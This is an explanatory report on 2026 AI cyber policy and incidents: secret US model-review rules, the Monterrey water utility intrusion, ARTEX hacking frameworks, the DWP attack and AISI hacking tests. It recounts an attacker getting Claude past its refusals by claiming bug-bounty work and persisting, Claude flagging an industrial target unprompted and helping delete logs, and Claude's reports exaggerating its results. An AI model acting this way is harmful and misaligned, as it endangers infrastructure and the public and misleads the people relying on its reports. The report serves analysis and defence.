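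In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. The Canadian institute's argument for withholding dangerous test details applies to the benchmark, but not to the rules on who gets a model early or how long a review may take.

More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, who have seen the rules, over everyone else. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had left most smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings, although staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief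 executive favours open models, attended. Federal agencies also face a lawsuit over the secrecy. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported allegations that the framework could conceal corruption.

### How voluntary the review is

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote that the order could not lawfully have authorised such a requirement, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. The journal predicted that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

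But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product is not free to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

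The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order's promise not to require licences does not mention export controls. A model that the NSA has singled out for its hacking ability is an obvious candidate for such controls. The government could then use an official finding that a model is dangerous as grounds for restricting it, even though the developer submitted it voluntarily.

The case for calling this a licensing system is fairly strong, but it rests on two episodes from before the framework was finished. They show that the government can stop a release and is willing to do so. Nobody outside the process knows what happens to a developer that declines a review. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main complaint is that no public rule or court limits how a president uses this power, so he could delay one company's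 model and readily approve a rival's.

### Who should do the testing

Security agencies know things about attackers that a standards body does not. The NSA monitors foreign hackers, so it can judge whether a model's best attack would be new to them or years out of date. It can also build tests around flaws and targets that are too sensitive to discuss in public. If a test reveals a real danger to the power grid, the NSA and CISA are already responsible for warning operators and helping to protect them.

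The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. In a memorandum three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency that decides how dangerous a model is will therefore often want to use it, and secrecy makes it difficult to check whether that interest has affected the decision.

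A standards body can publish its methods and results so other researchers can find its mistakes. It has no use for the hacking ability it measures. Developers had also worked with CAISI voluntarily for two years. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the government should build on those tests instead of acquiring powers it might use to extract political concessions from developers.

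In practice, CAISI has been less open than this argument suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements also did not cover all frontier developers. What CAISI can publish depends on what the companies agree to and what its superiors in the administration allow.

The second of these limits became an issue in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said in its summary that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its reviews. The Wall Street Journal story it relied on, citing unnamed sources, said only that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the government put the order into effect. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let CAISI publish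 as much as possible, because its research helps American companies build better models and tests.

In July, CAISI and AISI released a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted that finding in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. He also demanded to know why CAISI "was blocked from publishing" its assessments.

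Both statements can be true. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that anyone can download, so CAISI needed no confidential access to test it, and the new framework does not cover it. All the evidence is consistent with a pause that applied only to American developers' unreleased models, a general pause that lasted a few weeks, or one that allowed exceptions. The July evaluation rules out a complete and lasting ban, but it does not show that CAISI can still publish what it learns about the models the order was written for.

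The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. As a compromise, it proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres have secure buildings and cyber specialists, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

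This would probably improve the technical quality of the decisions. It would do less for their independence, because the proposed centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. NIST's part in the plan looks more valuable and would be easy to carry out, since criteria for choosing a hospital or bank as a partner need not reveal how to attack one.

The TRAINS Taskforce had already shown that a standards body and the security agencies can test together, and CAISI's agreements of May 2026 provided for classified work. The disagreement is over who makes the decision and who may tell the public about it. The case for the NSA is strong for hacking tests that draw on current intelligence. It is much weaker for choosing partners and setting the rules of the review, which the order also puts security agencies in charge of, although neither task requires their secret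 information.

### The bills before Congress

Some observers saw the order as a step towards compulsory testing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order had created the hardest part of a compulsory system, a government benchmark for identifying when a model has become dangerous, but had attached no legal duty to it.

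Three proposals in Congress would add the duty. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement the executive order explicitly does not impose. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities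 grow.

All three would base the power to stop a model on a statute written for that purpose, rather than on export control law, which was not. They would also give a civilian department the leading role that the order gave to security agencies. A larger role for the Commerce Department would not by itself resolve the dispute over secrecy, since the department deleted its own announcement in May and CAISI's reported instructions to pause publication came from within the same administration. The Center for American Progress wants any law to require the government to disclose each restriction and let the developer challenge it in court.

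Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, developers would have kept submitting models under the unpublished framework until mid-2028.

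## The intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, January 2026

Officials in Britain and the United States cite the harm that attackers could do to infrastructure as one reason to test AI models for hacking skill. An early and well-documented attempt took place in January 2026 at Monterrey's water and drainage utility, in northern Mexico. An intruder using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models broke into the utility's office network but failed to get from there into its operational technology (OT).

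The utility was one victim of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign when it searched online for traces of recent attacks and found long conversations between the attacker and Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and Mexico City's civil registry. Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' log-in details, and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure cannot be a count of living individuals. The attacker mainly wanted the identities of government employees, but Gambit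 did not know whether the attacker had used them.

### From the office network to the control interface

Gambit asked Dragos, a US security firm that specialises in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion. Dragos published its findings on 6 May 2026 in *AI in the Breach*, after studying more than 350 recovered artefacts, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion, write the software for it, and revise that software as parts of it worked or failed. The attacker used the GPT models to analyse the data that came back and turn it into structured reports in Spanish.

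Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running a platform that links industrial equipment to office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through an internal web page. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for OT, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude classed the platform as a high-value target because of its importance to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. Two rounds of automated log-in attempts failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or gained any view of the utility's industrial operations.

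### What AI added

The clearest gain was speed. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program based on publicly known methods and kept improving it during the intrusion. It took a second program from a basic version to professional quality in two days. Dragos judged that work that would traditionally take days or weeks took hours with AI. This is an expert's estimate, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI, but the artefacts show that a great deal of custom software was produced in a short time.

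Jay Deen, who led the analysis at Dragos, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that Claude had also enabled "a wider expansion of activity" across several organisations' office networks. The GPT models' summaries probably helped too, because no small group could read 150 gigabytes of stolen files unaided. But Gambit found that the attacker had broken into several of the victims by hand. The security firm Trend Micro, which also obtained some of the attacker's conversations with Claude, reported in *Vibe Hacking* that the attacker supervised the model and corrected it whenever it went off course. Some attacks still failed because the victims had configured their networks well and the model could find no way further in.

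For infrastructure, AI's most important contribution was pointing the attacker to OT. Nothing in the records suggests that the attacker had any industrial expertise. Someone without it could have found out what the server did by looking up its software, but would first have needed a reason to look. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* notes that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into industrial ones. If models routinely point out industrial systems, more of those attackers will try to enter them.

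WaterISAC, which circulates security warnings among water utilities, reached a similar conclusion in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). It stressed that the attacker was pursuing a route to operational technology (OT) within hours of entering the office network. That leaves a utility little time to notice the office break-in before the attacker tries to enter OT.

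The argument is plausible, but one case is weak evidence for it. This attacker wanted personal data and lost interest in the industrial platform after two failed attempts. A criminal gang trying to extort money from a utility might have tried much harder.

### What AI did not supply

Claude did not get the attacker into the utility's operational technology (OT). The platform's log-in page asked for a single password, so a well-chosen one may have prevented a serious incident. Even after logging in, the attacker would have had to learn how the plant worked. The attacker never got that far, so it is unknown whether Claude could have helped with that step. Laboratory tests on simulated industrial systems provide better evidence on this question.

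In the Monterrey case, a model recognised an industrial platform and read its manuals. Disrupting a water supply requires more knowledge than that, so the case does not support the claim by Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". Dragos wrote that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to operational technology. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, examined records of other attackers' AI use and found that the attackers' own skill largely determined how much they got out of it.

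Without AI, the attackers who targeted three Ukrainian electricity distributors in December 2015 needed months of preparation to cause a blackout. They began at least six months beforehand, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016). A later study by CyOTE (2025), a US programme on industrial cyber security, traced the groundwork back to May 2014.

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Monterrey, 2026 |
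|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 19 months | Pursued a route to OT within hours of entering the office network |
| Finding the industrial systems | The attackers did it themselves | Claude did it without being asked |
| Getting into them | Stolen passwords worked | Two rounds of log-in attempts failed |
| Physical effect | Breakers opened at more than 50 substations; about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours | None |

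The 19 months in Ukraine cover a whole operation against three companies, while the few hours in Monterrey cover only the first steps towards OT at one, so the two figures do not show that AI makes such attacks thousands of times faster. The attackers in Ukraine also flooded one company's customer-service centre with calls so that customers could not report the power cut. Robert Lee, who helped investigate, described the attack as "highly coordinated with very professional logistics" in Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016). AI of the kind used in Monterrey might have shortened the months of searching through office networks, but it is much less clear that it would have replaced the people who planned and timed the blackout.

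An attack on another water system would be a closer match, but the best-known recent case is hard to use as a comparison. In July 2026 attackers interfered with equipment that Minnesota water systems use for remote monitoring and control. Fortune (2026) reported that the city of Braham asked residents to use less water for a few hours while staff worked out why its plant was offline. Investigators had not established whether one group was behind all the incidents, and it is unclear whether AI played a part.

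Dragos's judgement about what models could contribute also soon became outdated. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at this widely used family of industrial controllers. The agencies said this dramatically reduced the expertise an attacker needed. They believed the attackers were still exploring systems and preparing, and the controllers most at risk were poorly protected ones that anyone could reach from the internet. The attacker in Monterrey, by contrast, never reached a controller.

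### How far to trust the account

The investigators of the Mexican campaign had unusually direct evidence. They could read the attacker's requests to the models, the models' replies and the resulting software. Without those records, nobody could have known that Claude picked out the industrial platform without being asked. By contrast, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the US electricity industry's threat-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, relied on publicly available information.

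Trend Micro found a server that the attacker had left exposed. Conversations on it described break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January, and Trend Micro later matched the activity to the campaign that Gambit had reported. This is good independent evidence that the campaign happened and that the attacker used Claude. The account of the water utility intrusion, however, depends on Dragos's reading of material that Gambit recovered, so Dragos and Gambit are not independent sources for it.

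A model's output can wrongly indicate that a command worked, so the attacker's conversations with it are better evidence of what the attacker tried than of what the attacker achieved. The firms' victim counts also differ, with Gambit counting nine government agencies and Dragos counting 11 organisations and the water utility.

Several of the supposed victims deny that anyone broke in. The tax authority said it had found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. The Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. Clean logs are weak evidence because the attacker had asked Claude to help delete logs. But the denials are a reason to treat the full list of victims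 and the amount of data stolen as Gambit's claims rather than settled facts.

Both firms had a commercial interest in their findings. Gambit published its research on the day it announced US$61 million in funding, and the story of a hacker using a well-known chatbot to steal from a government was good publicity. Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks, and its report recommends more such monitoring. Dragos argued that passwords, firewalls and other preventive measures are increasingly inadequate on their own, but a password appears to have kept the attacker out at Monterrey. A better argument for monitoring is that an outside firm uncovered the campaign, after the attacker had spent weeks inside government networks.

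However, Dragos also said that public discussion had sometimes exaggerated the threat, and that its investigations had not found AI attacking industrial systems autonomously. This makes its central findings about the utility more credible, because a firm that wanted only to frighten customers would have left it out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

The attacker claimed to be working on a "bug bounty", a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. When the attacker asked Claude to hide the work, it objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". Trend Micro found that Claude also often refused when the attacker named a government body as the target. The attacker kept trying different approaches until Claude complied. Claude then carried out thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

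Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal. It also said it uses examples of misuse to train Claude, and that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included "probes" that can interrupt misuse. The company did not dispute that the attacker had got past its safeguards.

OpenAI's account of the attack changed between February and May. Gambit said the attacker had asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through networks and on the chance of being caught. OpenAI replied in February that it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its models had refused to comply. In May it acknowledged to Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the hacked systems. It called such analysis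 "inherently dual use", because security teams do the same work when they investigate a break-in, and said it had banned the accounts.

The two statements are compatible if the models refused to help with hacking but agreed to summarise the results. OpenAI is right that a request to summarise many files may look innocent. But its description of the campaign as the work of "non-OpenAI models" understates what GPT-4.1 contributed, because someone who steals a huge number of files needs to know what is in them.

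Bans have a limited effect on an attacker who can open another account or choose another model. Cisco Talos watched one attacker abandon a model that refused a request and switch to an uncensored version that complied. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked related activity in which attackers also used commercial models. That campaign reached a transport organisation, government ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and its servers were still running in June 2026, four months after Gambit exposed the first attacks.

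The case also exposes a gap in the American review of new models, which reportedly covers only those with state-of-the-art abilities. GPT-4.1 was well behind OpenAI's best models when the attacker used it, and Claude mostly applied known methods quickly. A test only for exceptional hacking skill could miss both kinds of help. AISI's tests of safeguards are more relevant to the Mexican case, where the attacker succeeded by persisting after a model had at first refused.

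## Automated attacks on public bodies and infrastructure in autumn 2026

The attacker in the Mexican campaign steered Claude closely and corrected its mistakes. In November 2025, a month before that campaign began, Anthropic had reported an espionage operation in which Claude worked with much less supervision. Anthropic blamed a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it said was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, Claude mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws in them, moved from machine to machine and analysed what it found. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion,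 for example to approve the step from studying a network to attacking it.

Outside security researchers questioned how much this showed. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders or check Anthropic's account. The group had also relied mostly on common, freely available hacking tools. A percentage of "the work" is hard to interpret, because a model may send thousands of requests while a person makes the few choices that decide whether an intrusion succeeds. Anthropic said that Claude's reports exaggerated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so people had to check them. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, nevertheless concluded from only a few break-ins that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare".

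Similar attacks did not increase sharply at once. As late as 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, security agencies in several countries were reporting such a rise.

### ARTEX and the official warnings

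The agencies attribute much of the change to what they call agentic offensive frameworks, free programs that turn an ordinary AI model into a hacking agent. The user states a goal in plain language. The framework breaks it into tasks, gives them to AI agents with standard hacking tools, and feeds back the results so the agents can decide what to try next. Italy's cybersecurity agency described attacks in which one agent coordinated five others that searched for targets, broke in and kept their access. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours without human help, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

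The best-known framework is ARTEX. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), and criminals were using it by August. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. Investigators who examined copies that attackers were running found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The FBI attributed their popularity to a balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. The American review of new models would probably not have covered the ones these attackers preferred.

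The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) counts 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count shows how widely the tool spread rather than how many people used it in attacks.

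The American notices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI, because an executive order by President Trump required agencies to use it (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). AI researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the agencies were describing attacks that used commercial and freely downloadable models.

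Britain's NCSC published its own account on 24 November, which Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). CISA followed on 1 December with *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and the FBI widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). None of these agencies gave a total number of incidents.

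| Agency | Statement | Attacks seen since | Victims | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 13 November | At least August | Organisations in ten sectors, including finance, energy and health care | No total, but details of two campaigns |
| NCSC | 24 November | September | Organisations in several sectors | "A marked rise" |
| Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre | Late November | – | Organisations and infrastructure operators in at least two sectors | First confirmed cases |
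| CISA | 1 December | – | Federal, state, local and tribal governments; infrastructure operators | "Numerous" |
| FBI | 5 December | At least October | Government, law enforcement and other infrastructure sectors | None |

The FBI described two campaigns. In one, attackers who wanted money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts.

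State-backed groups have adopted the same tools. Microsoft said it had evidence that prominent Chinese government hacking groups were using ARTEX (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). An intelligence service that could build its own software may still prefer a free, widely used tool because it saves money and makes the user harder to identify.

### The attack on Britain's benefits department

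The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits. It detected suspicious activity on the evening of 25 November, the day after the NCSC's warning, and took many of its public systems offline the next day, according to *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026). ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that by 28 November the department had confirmed that the incident was a deliberate attack.

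The shutdown disrupted new claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, and for personal independence payment, which supports disabled people. It also disrupted changes to existing claims and a service for reporting a death to several government bodies at once. Regular payments continued, and the department put 600 extra staff on its helplines. The universal credit site returned after six days, but the online services for pensions and personal independence payment were still down on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

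The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government did not name a suspect or say which agency had made the assessment. The department said it had found no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

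Downing Street's wording fits the published evidence better than Burnham's second version. The government may have better, unreleased evidence. It also has a reason to stress AI, because an attack by a new kind of tool sounds harder to prevent than an ordinary one. In January the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed over many years, so the department may well have been vulnerable even to attacks that didn't use AI.

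### How investigators infer that AI took part

Investigators usually see only the victim's side of an attack, so they have to judge who or what sent the requests that reached the victim's computers. In its December notice, the FBI described three behaviors that suggest an AI agent: making decisions faster than a person, quickly altering failed requests, and using passwords it has just discovered.

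Quick, sensible corrections are better evidence of an AI agent than speed alone. For decades, attackers have used ordinary scripts to scan and attack thousands of machines, and a script is faster than any AI model. But a simple script works through a fixed list and moves on when an item fails, whereas an agent can read the error message and change its next request. Sensible corrections made seconds apart are therefore hard to attribute to either a simple script or a person typing. They do not show how much a person was in charge, because someone may have chosen the target, set the goal and approved each stage.

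Some frameworks also leave identifying marks in their traffic or files, but an attacker can remove these or replace them with harmless-looking ones. The FBI warned that network addresses linked to past attacks may now belong to innocent users.

How confident investigators should be in a sign of AI use also depends on how common AI-enabled attacks are. Suppose a pattern of activity appears in 90% of attacks that use AI agents and in 20% of attacks that do not. If one attack in ten uses an agent, an attack that shows the pattern has a 33% chance of being AI-enabled. If half of all attacks use an agent, the chance rises to 82%. The same evidence therefore justified more confidence in late November 2026 than in the spring. But investigators estimate how common such attacks are partly by counting earlier cases they identified by the same signs, so if the signs are misleading, the error carries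 into later judgements.

Records from the attacker's side are much better evidence. Anthropic could read what GTG-1002 had asked Claude to do, and investigators of the Mexican campaign recovered the attacker's conversations. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek models also came from ARTEX systems under attackers' control. But these records come mostly from attackers who were careless or who used a company's model through its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with the model's developer. The most popular models among ARTEX users may therefore differ from those that careful attackers use.

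Investigators can also miss the use of AI. A model used to plan the attack, write the deceptive email or sort the stolen files may leave no trace in the victim's network, and an attacker can tell an agent to slow down so that its speed is less likely to reveal it. The NCSC said the present frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be designed mainly for stealth. Current counts of AI-enabled attacks probably overrepresent the tools that are easiest to detect.

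No published record from the attacker's side supports the government's claim about the DWP. The only public evidence for it is the pace of the activity and a vague reference to its "nature". Given how many similar attacks agencies were reporting at the time, AI use is likely, but its role is unknown.

### Whether there were more attacks

The evidence for an increase is good, although nobody has measured its size well. Several national agencies reported it independently within a few weeks. The increase also fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems that lacked security fixes.

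Some of the apparent rise in AI-enabled attacks may come from better recognition. Once the FBI had described ARTEX, organisations knew what to look for and could label incidents that they would previously have recorded as ordinary break-ins. However, companies that help victims respond to attacks told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, as Greig reported, and relabelling cannot explain a rise in the total. These companies profit from demand for their services, though, and their figures cover only victims who called them. The figures also do not show what caused the rise, but AI is a likely cause of much of it because the rise came soon after free frameworks spread.

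The breaches that many American government bodies disclosed that autumn, including the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA and the FBI, are weaker evidence. Otto reported links to AI frameworks for only some of the recent breaches, naming those at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a non-profit organisation. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with such tools. Skinner reported that officials blamed technical faults, not attacks, for most of a series of outages that affected Microsoft platforms, the NSA and others in the same weeks.

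### Whether attackers became more skilled

The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the hacking tools the agents used offered only what attackers could already get. It said good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. CISA agreed that the frameworks do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they target.

The frameworks do add speed and persistence. According to the FBI, attackers in some intrusions went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Canadian officials gave the same figure for cases they had handled, though they and the FBI may have been describing the same incidents. An agent also searches more thoroughly than a person would. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Attacking many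 organisations at once also takes little extra effort. A group that succeeds against 2% of its targets can expect one break-in from 50 attempts and 20 from 1,000.

The evidence is less clear for beginners. The FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and Italy's agency thought the frameworks gave inexperienced attackers a reach they had rarely had before. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used log-in details stolen in past incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second log-in check.

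But running a framework also takes some skill. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language criminal forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray was watching for services that would run the tools for paying customers, as criminals already do with ransomware. Until such services are common, the frameworks probably help people who know a little about hacking more than those who know nothing.

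According to Greig, Amazon said that Chinese hackers had used a similar framework called Cairn to break into several universities in Asia, and had allegedly discovered a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, in the process. Finding such a flaw is harder than exploiting a known one, so if the claim is right, it suggests a new ability that the NCSC's description doesn't cover. The Italian agency also saw agents write malicious code during an attack to get past security software. These examples don't change the general finding that most of these attacks succeeded through old weaknesses, but they suggest that it may not stay true.

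### Whether essential services stopped

The DWP case is the clearest documented disruption of an essential service. Its direct cause was the department's decision to switch off its own systems as a precaution, much as Colonial Pipeline had done in 2021. People who already received benefits were still paid, but those who had just lost a job or become disabled faced a harder and perhaps slower claim, which is serious for someone with no savings.

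Other reports give little detail about the consequences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC said some attacks had caused downtime and others had given the intruders a foothold for later use. The NCSC did not say which services had stopped or for how long. Canada's government warned that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed security fixes. CISA and the Swiss agency confirmed attacks on infrastructure operators but did not report that power, water or treatment had failed. The intruders may have reached only the operators' office networks.

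The August 2026 warning about Siemens industrial controllers involved physical equipment more directly. Starks (2026), in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, described attackers' use of AI against these controllers as possibly a first, but the agencies thought the attackers were still preparing. In the autumn, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Swiss officials confirmed attacks on Swiss infrastructure operators at about the same time, so the forecast looks cautious unless it refers to attacks that stop a service.

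The attacks in autumn 2026 show that large numbers of attackers use AI, which supports part of the case for making cyber risk a priority at AI safety institutes. They provide much less evidence that these attackers can cause failures that spread from one essential service to another.

Faster attacks may still cause more disruption by making precautionary shutdowns more common. A defender with three hours to act has little time to find out which systems an intruder has reached, and may have to disconnect every system. The FBI recommended that organisations cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards. If a false alarm triggered this in an office, some employees would lose an hour's work. A utility would need to be much more careful about which machines it let a program disconnect, because disconnecting the wrong one could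 interrupt the service it provides.

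## Testing single hacking skills: task suites, time horizons and joint exercises

After an attack, investigators often have only poor evidence of what an AI agent did. AI safety institutes try to find out beforehand what a model could do by giving it hacking exercises in a closed environment. The simplest exercises test one skill at a time. AISI calls its set of these exercises the narrow cyber suite, and uses it to score individual models and to estimate how fast AI's hacking ability is growing.

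### The tasks and the scores

The suite contained 95 capture-the-flag tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder reported that two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks. In some of these, the model must exploit a program's mistakes in handling memory or unpack disguised malware.

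AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. The counts below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which used only 70 of the tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones.

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
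| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A run succeeds only if the model retrieves the flag, with no partial credit. In the July comparison, AISI gave each model five attempts at every task and averaged the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more generous version that AISI also uses, in which testers tell the model whether it has solved the task, so it can keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of budget. This seems fair for hacking, because an intruder usually finds out at once whether a stolen password works.

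In late 2023 the best models completed apprentice tasks in less than 9% of attempts. Two years later they succeeded about half the time, and the AI Security Institute had seen a model complete an expert task for the first time. Progress after that was much faster. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tier and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%. Two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%.

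GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored too close together to rank. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example 21 tasks tried five times each, and in that case GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, also calls the two scores comparable. Both models scored at least 16 points higher than the older pair, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

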